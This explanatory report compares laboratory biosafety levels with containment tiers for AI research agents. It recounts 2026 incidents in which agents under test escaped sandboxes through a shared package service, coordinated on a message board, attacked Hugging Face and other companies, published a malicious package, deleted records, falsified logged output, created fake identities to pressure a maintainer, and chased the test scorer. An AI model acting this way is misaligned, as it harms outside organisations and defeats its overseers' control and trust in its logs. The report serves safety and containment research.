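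Singapore's case is less clear. Staff were supposed to wear masks when they handled SARS virus but not for other work in the same room. Stricter precautions for everyone who entered might well have protected the student, whatever was in his sample. But the laboratory did not fully meet the standard for level 3, its existing level. It lacked gauges to show whether air was flowing inward, and its freezer for dangerous viruses was outside in the level 2 area. Its safety manual had three pages on level 3 work, including a one-page floor plan. Della-Porta and colleagues recommended structural changes to bring the laboratory up to the standard, so assigning it a higher level would have achieved little by itself.

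Requiring Pirbright to sterilise its liquid waste with heat would probably have prevented the foot-and-mouth outbreak, though the site already held the highest category for animal diseases. Laboratories working with human pathogens at level 3 or 4 had to use heat before releasing liquid waste, while Pirbright could use chemicals. Foot-and-mouth disease poses almost no danger to people, so the virus belonged at level 1 on the scale for human pathogens. Two laboratories could therefore both be "category 4" but have different requirements for treating liquid waste. More air filters or protective suits would have made no difference, because the Health and Safety Executive, which inspected the laboratories after the outbreak, found no failure in their air systems.

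The accident in Taipei happened at level 4, the strictest level. In December 2003 a researcher at a military institute caught SARS, most likely while cleaning up waste that had spilled inside the containment equipment. He travelled to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill, but infected nobody. Although the laboratory had the right equipment, he did not use all the protection the task required.

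A stricter level would not have led Merial to warn the institute either. Communication failures can occur at any level, and they do the most damage where one group's containment depends on another's. A high level may even discourage questions if people take it as proof that somebody has already checked.

### How many accidents laboratories report

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reviews accidents reported in journals and the news. The researchers found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, from 51 pathogens in all. Eight died, three of them after infection with a bacterium that causes meningitis. The researchers also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen left the laboratory by accident. They warned that relying on public reports had biased their results.

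*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reports 712 infections from 2000 to 2024, including 276 in research laboratories. The total is more than twice the earlier count, which suggests that such counts can miss many infections. Three additional years are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so much of it probably comes from how the two teams searched and what they included.

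The United States has better data for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls select agents. Laboratories that hold them must report every theft, loss or release to the Federal Select Agent Program, run by CDC and APHIS, the agriculture department's animal and plant health service. The program's annual report for 2024 was published in September 2025. APHIS said in its announcement of the report that laboratories were compliant overall and that none of a "small number" of incidents had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

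The program's report to Congress for 2019, published by the advocacy group Judicial Watch, lists 219 releases, none of which caused illness, and 13 losses. One of the program's charts attributes 138 releases to people handling material outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, and only nine to mechanical failure. Many "releases" are therefore possible exposures inside a laboratory, and the total is a poor guide to how often pathogens reach the public.

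### Why accident rates are mostly unknown

To calculate an accident rate, researchers need to know how much work laboratories did as well as how many accidents they had. No worldwide register records the hours laboratories spend at each biosafety level or how often they carry out risky procedures. Accident counts alone can mislead. If level 2 laboratories reported ten infections in a million hours of work and level 3 laboratories reported two in 50,000 hours, level 3 would have fewer infections but four times the infection rate.

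Accident counts are also unreliable. CDC discovered its anthrax accident because a door was hard to open, and Dugway shipped live spores for more than a decade before a customer noticed. A laboratory worker with a mild fever may never connect it to their work. Laboratories at higher containment levels usually face more inspections and stricter reporting duties, so they may report a larger share of their accidents and look more dangerous than they are.

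Even accurate infection rates would not settle whether higher containment levels are safer. Level 3 laboratories handle pathogens that infect people through the air, and level 2 laboratories mostly don't. If both had the same infection rate, level 3 containment might still be preventing many infections. A fair test would compare the same pathogen and the same procedure at two levels, but no responsible laboratory would run it with a deadly pathogen. The claim that higher levels are safer therefore rests mainly on engineering evidence, such as measurements of how many particles a filter stops and whether air flows inward. Those measurements reveal little about mislabelled samples or unreported warnings.

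Defenders of graded containment can reply that accident reports leave out the accidents it prevented, and the inquiries contain some evidence for this. At Pirbright, inspectors worried that one experimental procedure could release virus into the room, but judged that the inward airflow and filters would have kept it inside the building. The repaired drains stopped the second leak. No illness followed 219 US releases, as one would expect if back-up precautions worked, though many of those exposures may have been too slight to infect anyone.

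Fatal bacterial infections among laboratory workers fell sharply after ventilated safety cabinets came into use in the 1960s. Medicine and laboratory habits were improving at the same time, so the cabinets can't account for the whole decline. Blacksell and colleagues call for a formal worldwide system for reporting laboratory infections and escapes. To measure how much protection each containment level adds, such a system would also have to record near misses and hours worked.

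## AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute broke into, or tried to attack, real systems outside their assigned tasks. The serious cases all happened during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack computers by giving it a practice target. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into the target and retrieve a hidden piece of secret text called the "flag". To measure a model's full ability, testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks, which leaves containment to restrain an agent that has been told to attack something.

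### OpenAI's agents and the shared package service

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. Many sandboxes used the same credential to access this service. The service could undermine both boundaries OpenAI was relying on, the one between the agents and the internet and the one between agents working on different tasks.

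OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes early signs in training runs in May. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open without internet access. It tried to get online through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential let them write files to the service, so they could post without breaking into it. By May 26 agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to get online, partly by using information from the message board.

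An internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident, in early July, did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff had diagnosed most of the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.

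The run continued until the agents' traffic knocked out the service late on July 4. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service with the known route to administrator rights closed. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. After the repairs, sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access still depended on a service that had it.

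Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active, and they soon set up another board. On July 10 one of them posted 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These belonged to Hugging Face users and were already exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in a user's account at another company.

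Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster there, some with keys left behind by earlier agents. On July 20 staff found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. The July 19 alert came eight days after the intrusion began and 54 days after agents first got online through the package service.

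The agents escaped onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The boundary between agents, however, was open from the start, because the package service connected environments that people were treating as separate, as the shared drains did at Pirbright.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

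OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join the board when the company allowed them more reasoning. An agent with an impossible task also keeps running after others have finished, so it is not possible to separate the effect of the task from the effect of a long run using these figures.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A summary by the team's Redwood member (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents'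 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The main model was an internal one, trained for persistence, that OpenAI never meant to release.

The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions to copy. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company for clues about this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. OpenAI's shorter account also mentions this mistaken belief, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. It still matters for prevention,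 because locking away the answers would not have removed the motive METR describes.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made a command's logged output differ from what the command would have produced. All the examples METR saw were small trials. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations are describing different logs or different runs.

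Nearly all the data in METR's investigation came from July 7 to 13, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of the sightings in May and the alert on June 27 therefore comes only from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent a story that reflects so badly on it, but nobody outside the company has checked whether there were other warnings.

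### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. Anthropic stopped all of the tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. In each, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environments were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied them, and neither company knew about the connection.

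The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 in four runs of one exercise. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. When the agent had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that it also deleted records. In all four runs, the agent recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

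In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the agent had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it could see gave the year as 2026.

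The third agent, running on an internal research model, could not reach its practice target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident, which was the earliest. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The agent tried to abort the task as impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into third parties' systems. The AI agent that Anthropic used to search for transcripts in its July review overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for a separate METR investigation. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, found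 no other case as severe.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and up to three or four months to find the others, the earliest of which dated from April. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

By September 9 Anthropic had also changed its explanation. It had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but now thought that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. In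 a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

The change of explanation matters less for containment than for training. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. A closed network connection would have worked regardless of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the agent's argument that everything was simulated.

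### Why six runs in 141,006 is not a breach rate

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found breaches in six of them, or about one in 23,500. This low rate offers limited reassurance because the total counts runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online, and some of those had no open internet connection. Those runs can't show what the agent would have done with one.

The chance of this kind of breach is the chance that the boundary is open multiplied by the chance that an agent then goes through it and acts on outside systems. Anthropic has not published the first number, and the second can't be calculated without it. If the boundary had been open in a tenth of the runs, six breaches would mean one in about 2,350 open runs. If it had been open in only 100 runs, the rate would be 6%. The number of breaches alone therefore doesn't show how well the agents behaved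 when the boundary was open.

The count of breaches also has problems. The fourth incident was not in the original set, and adding it brought the total to seven runs. Four of those runs repeated one exercise against one company, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### A British test with internet access left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access deliberately, not through a misconfigured network, so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

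In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

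On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had been active for about three days. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test while it ran.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. AISI expected the agents to use the internet only for their task, but they also used it for other things. It had neither enforced this limit nor specifically told the agents to keep to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this access, which AISI gave deliberately, from access that Anthropic gave by accident, but in both cases nothing blocked the agents. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

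AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 is closer to a breach rate than Anthropic's figure, because AISI deliberately enabled internet access for the test. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Because the runs influenced one another, the percentages would be a poor forecast for another test.

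### Other developers and milder cases

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include agents that faked results, which an agent can do without leaving its sandbox, so the count covers more than containment breaches.

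Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts a group of smaller cases into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the four earlier incidents.

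### What the incidents have in common

| Incident | Intended boundary | Kind of breach | Time to detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | No internet access; no contact between separate agents | Escape to the internet; open boundary between agents | First signs seen in late May; 54 days to the alert that led to a shutdown | Intrusion at Hugging Face; misuse of accounts and systems at two other companies' customers |
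| Anthropic, January | No internet access | Open boundary | About seven months | Break-ins at third parties |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April | No internet access | Open boundary | Up to three or four months | Three organisations compromised, with data taken and records deleted at one; 15 systems ran malicious code |
| AISI, July | Internet for the assigned task only | Open boundary, by choice | About three days | None found |

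Agents often acted outside their test environments when they could not finish the task inside them. Most of the discussion on OpenAI's message board concerned unsolved tasks, and in three of Anthropic's four incidents the agent had trouble reaching its target or had lost it. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw agents behave this way when they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

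No developer stopped a serious breach by monitoring the agents' actions in real time. OpenAI and AISI learned of their breaches from general security tools, and Anthropic from reading old transcripts. Detection was fastest at AISI, where an ordinary network monitor flagged the agent's traffic as suspicious and staff ended the runs at once. OpenAI had an alert within a day of its agents gaining administrator rights in June, but the run was allowed to continue, so the early alert did not help.

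OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, and Anthropic needed to check that a barrier was in place. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and discoveries, so what each could do depended on what hundreds of others had already found.

### From cybersecurity tests to ordinary research

Most of these agents had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of a released product. An agent asked to speed up a training program has no such instructions, so the tests are a poor guide to how often it would attack an outside system. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells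 them to carry out a cyberattack.

Some of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, however. The OpenAI agents that first tried to get online in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, and Anthropic's October cases included internal use. These breaches were far milder than the intrusion at Hugging Face, but nobody had told the agents to attack anything. The hundredfold reduction may also offer little reassurance inside an AI company, because OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without the safeguards in its products.

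## What a containment tier for a research agent should depend on

Five properties of a research project could help decide its containment tier: the model's capability, its permitted autonomy, its access, its task, and any safeguards the developer has turned off. All five contributed to the breaches of 2026, and a tier based on only one would sometimes be badly wrong. In biology, a containment level based only on a pathogen's risk group has the same limitation.

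### Five factors and where each one fails

For containment, capability means an agent's ability to find weaknesses in its environment and do damage outside it. A tier based on capability alone would have been too light for Anthropic's earliest incident, which involved the oldest of the four models. Even the newer models didn't need their full ability. Anthropic found that the agents in the three incidents it described in July had used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so a much weaker model might have done the same once the boundary was open. Relying on capability alone can also make a tier too strict, as it would for a very capable model that only speeds up training code on an offline machine.

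Permitted autonomy covers how long an agent may work between human checks and which actions it may take without approval. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox. But the agent that speeds up code could work alone for a week on its offline machine without harming anything outside. A short, attended session also doesn't make wide access safe. In the staged theft of credentials at Anthropic, an employee had started the session and given the instruction.

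An agent's access is everything it can reach through its credentials, network connections, computing power and contact with other agents. On paper, many of OpenAI's sandboxes had very little access, but they were connected to a shared package service that could reach the internet. A reviewer who looked only at the access on paper would have missed that connection and chosen a light tier. Reviewers therefore have to count what each connected system can reach and judge whether the agent could take that system over, which depends on the agent's capability.

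A containment tier should take into account whether the task rewards an agent for probing its surroundings and whether the agent can solve it by permitted means. Cybersecurity tests reward probing. Anthropic notes that they favor persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. But a task's subject is an unreliable guide. OpenAI describes a training task that, judged by its subject, would have seemed like harmless office work. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its machine, gained full control of it and changed the time that way. The training process then rewarded it for succeeding.

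Developers can't assume that their tasks are solvable. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Strict containment can also make a task unsolvable. In its system card (a safety document) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, for example because the sandbox was too restrictive, or when an outage blocked its work. A higher containment tier may therefore make an agent more likely to try to get around its restrictions, unless the developer also adapts the task to those restrictions.

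The last factor is which safeguards are missing from a run. These can include filters on dangerous requests, monitors that block risky actions, and the standing instructions that a product gives its model. Anthropic's agents ran without the filters and monitors but kept their safety training, though some of the company's test versions lack that too. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The automated check on actions in Claude Code would have blocked only two, so a rule that allowed light containment whenever that check was running would have let the third happen.

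### What the published scales leave out

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and environment. A capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from access to tools, which it counts as part of "agency". An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

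*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) goes further and rates capability and permission on separate five-step scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil wrote the framework for business systems. Its permission scale resembles the autonomy levels, but the steps don't match exactly.

| Level | User's role, from Feng and colleagues | What the agent may do, from Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
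| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Carry out a single task when a person asks |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and work, and can take over | Recommend actions that people then carry out |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent plans and acts | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo each step or other protection |
| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
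| 5 | Observer: watches, with only an emergency off-switch | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand |

The autonomy levels barely distinguish one research agent from another, because most agents that run experiments unattended would be at level 4 or 5. A two-hour run and a 34-hour run can be at the same level. The "user" who approves a level 4 agent's actions may also be another AI agent, so level 4 doesn't guarantee human approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that level 5 may be justified in a closed environment such as a sandbox. That assumes the sandbox works, so it can't help a developer decide how strong the sandbox should be.

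In the ExxonMobil framework, an agent's capability sets the highest permission it could have, and reviewers then lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the team must redesign the system. One of the company's systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is capable of level 4 work but has permission only for level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another is capable of level 3 but may only advise engineers, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

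Permission defines what an agent should do, and a breach begins when the agent does something else. OpenAI's agents had no permission to go online or to contact agents on other tasks, and a lower permission level would not have closed the route they used. Zheng and colleagues rate a system as a whole, because agents that are each at capability level 3 can reach level 4 together. That matters for research agents, but the systems Zheng and colleagues rate were designed as groups. OpenAI's agents formed a group that nobody had planned, so no reviewer would have known to rate it.

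The third scale comes closest to covering access. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the systems it can reach, its blast radius, whether people can undo its actions, and the ways data can leave. A single score of 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, so many low scores can't hide one serious risk. In one example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but is placed in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

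That rule is too coarse for research agents, because full autonomy alone puts an agent in the top tier. The agent that speeds up code on an offline machine would share a tier with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The framework also leaves capability out of the score, and none of its twelve dimensions covers an unsolvable task or missing safeguards. Its tiers mainly call for governance measures, such as outside validation and regulatory reporting at the top, so a developer would still have to decide what kind of sandbox each tier requires. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member, which would not account for the extra ability that Zheng and colleagues found in groups.

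### A simple expression for expected harm

The five factors can be combined in one expression:

**expected harm = N × p × q × D**

*N* is the number of runs. *p* is the chance that the agent tries to act outside its boundary in a run. *q* is the chance that containment then fails, and *D* is the damage within the agent's reach if it does. At an open boundary, *q* is 1. If *D* is the blast radius, the result is an upper estimate.

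The task and any missing safeguards mostly affect *p*. More time also raises *p* because the agent has more opportunities to overstep. Access mostly affects *D*, while capability affects both *q* and *D*. The table compares two imaginary projects using invented numbers.

| | Weaker model with wide access | Stronger model with no outside access |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Repairs jobs on a live cluster, with powerful credentials | Takes a cybersecurity test on an offline machine |
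| Runs (*N*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of overstepping (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance containment then fails (*q*) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage within reach (*D*) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $20,000 |

The stronger model oversteps ten times as often and could do ten times the damage, but the weaker model's project has 50 times the expected harm, so that project needs further containment, such as narrower credentials. This result depends heavily on the stronger model's machine being offline. If someone leaves it connected in one run out of 100, *q* rises to about 1 in 100, and the stronger model's expected harm rises to about $2 million, twice the weaker model's. The stronger model's tier would therefore have to include checking that the machine is disconnected before each run.

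Good behavior doesn't necessarily justify a lighter tier. Claude Mythos Preview appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of its tendencies alone, but Anthropic concluded that its greater abilities, and the new uses they allowed, brought more risk. Suppose a new model oversteps half as often as the old one, but when it does, it is three times as likely to defeat containment and can do three times the damage. Its expected harm is then 4.5 times the old model's (0.5 × 3 × 3).

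Developers have few real values for *p*, and a single developer's values could differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the task. In internal use of Mythos Preview, mostly of earlier versions, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses from the model. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried an independent risk, about 5% of long runs with 500 completions would include an attempt. The true share is probably lower, because attempts cluster in blocked tasks. By contrast, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the simulation of its own incident.

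The expression has two weaknesses that a better estimate of *p* would not fix. It gives the same value to a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a certain loss of $1 million, so a developer may also want a fixed limit on *D* that applies however unlikely a breach seems. It also holds *q* constant, but the barrier around OpenAI's agents weakened with each discovery they shared, because once one agent had found a way to get online, others could reuse it.

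### Measuring a model that might defeat its containment

To estimate *q* and *D*, a developer needs to know what a model can do, but it has to contain the model before measuring that. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests, which it runs before release because it doesn't yet know the model's capabilities. A capability test is therefore a research project that needs its own tier, and it is riskier than most. To find a model's limits, testers switch off safeguards, allow long runs, set tasks that no earlier model has solved and repeat them many times. These choices all raise *N* or *p*, so the test may need stronger containment than much of the model's later work.

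Choosing a tier after training ends would be too late. OpenAI's agents were already probing the package service during training in May. A model's abilities also change during training, so an earlier score can become outdated.

Testers should test the sandbox before using it to test the model. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is done under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that each task in the main test is solvable in principle.

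The second sandbox may also have weaknesses, but it gives testers a chance to discover that the inner one has failed before anyone outside is harmed. Even if a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, its true chance of success could still be about 1% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 100 escapes in 10,000 attempts. An agent doing ordinary work would try to escape much less often than one instructed to, which is somewhat reassuring, but agents in a long cybersecurity test may try just as hard.

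In 2026, Anthropic tried a quicker check before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company. It restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours and ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, including replaying a week of real coding requests and pressing the model to steal its own weights. Testers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents.

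Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated testing system had trouble imitating very long sessions, and the worst behavior was so rare that finding it took many transcripts. A small group of users couldn't reproduce the variety of work across the company, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. More time would have helped with only some of these problems. Giving the model to more people for more kinds of tasks would have made the test more realistic, but would also have exposed more of the company to a model it had not yet evaluated.

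A model may also recognize that it is being tested. By examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavior tests. Anthropic thinks that rate is low enough for the tests, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably complete picture. But a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make *p* look too low. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Anthropic checked for this, and its monitoring of internal use found no instances.

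The opposite error can make a model look worse than it is. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two newer models in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how often they would do the same on the real internet.

Tests of ability and tests of behavior deserve different weight. A model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had poor tools, too little time or a reason to fail. A strong result can justify raising a tier at once, but a weak result or a record of good behavior gives much less reason to lower one.

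### Default rules for an unmeasured model

The easiest default is to give a new model the same tier as its predecessor until tests show a difference. This avoids delaying research and works well when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. AISI in effect followed this rule when it left internet access on for newer models. But when a new model is much more capable, its containment is out of date until someone measures the change.

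A developer can instead impose a short waiting period, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour check. This delays internal use by a day and may catch obvious dangers. But if the wait ends on a fixed date regardless of how much the testers have examined, a model can pass because time ran out.

Another option is to set the tier by comparing the agent's model with a known one. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. A rough comparison is faster than a full assessment, but it can miss important differences between models that look alike. OpenAI describes the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to Sol, but comparing their sizes would not reveal that the internal model was trained for persistence.

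The strictest default assumes that a model has a dangerous ability until the developer can rule it out. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) says that, based on early results, the company could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the top capability threshold in its safety policy. The company tightened isolation and network access, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had determined that Astra was critical, the first of its models to be rated so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This one case doesn't show how often the rule would restrict a harmless model.

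OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on August 28. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Many other projects waited while staff moved them to more secure environments, prioritizing safety research. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra, so the default rule accounts for only part of these delays and added costs.

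A strict default can also be hard to leave. If failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, a developer may never be able to rule the ability out, and the temporary tier becomes permanent. One remedy would be to relax restrictions one at a time, starting with projects that have little access, and watch what the agents do with the extra freedom.

Whether the strict rule is worth its cost depends on how often a model needs it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule costs $50 million in delays for each new model and that one model in ten needs it. The rule is worth its cost if it prevents more than $500 million of harm for each model that needs it. The developer bears the delay, but outsiders such as Hugging Face bear much of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to choose a default that is too light.

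## What makes one form of containment stronger than another

A tier has to specify containment measures, which fall into eight kinds. Reviewers can rank the options within each kind by strength, but a strong measure of one kind doesn't make up for a missing measure of another. In July 2026, for example, AISI's agents never left their sandboxes but still acted against real people and organisations, because AISI had given them open internet access.

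| Kind of measure | Light | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the code | Process limits on a shared machine | Container, then virtual machine | Separate hardware |
| Egress | Open internet | List of approved destinations | None |
| Credentials | A person's own, inside the sandbox | Narrow, temporary token, or keys held outside the sandbox | None |
| Shared services | Agents can read and write | Agents can only read | A separate copy for each run, or none |
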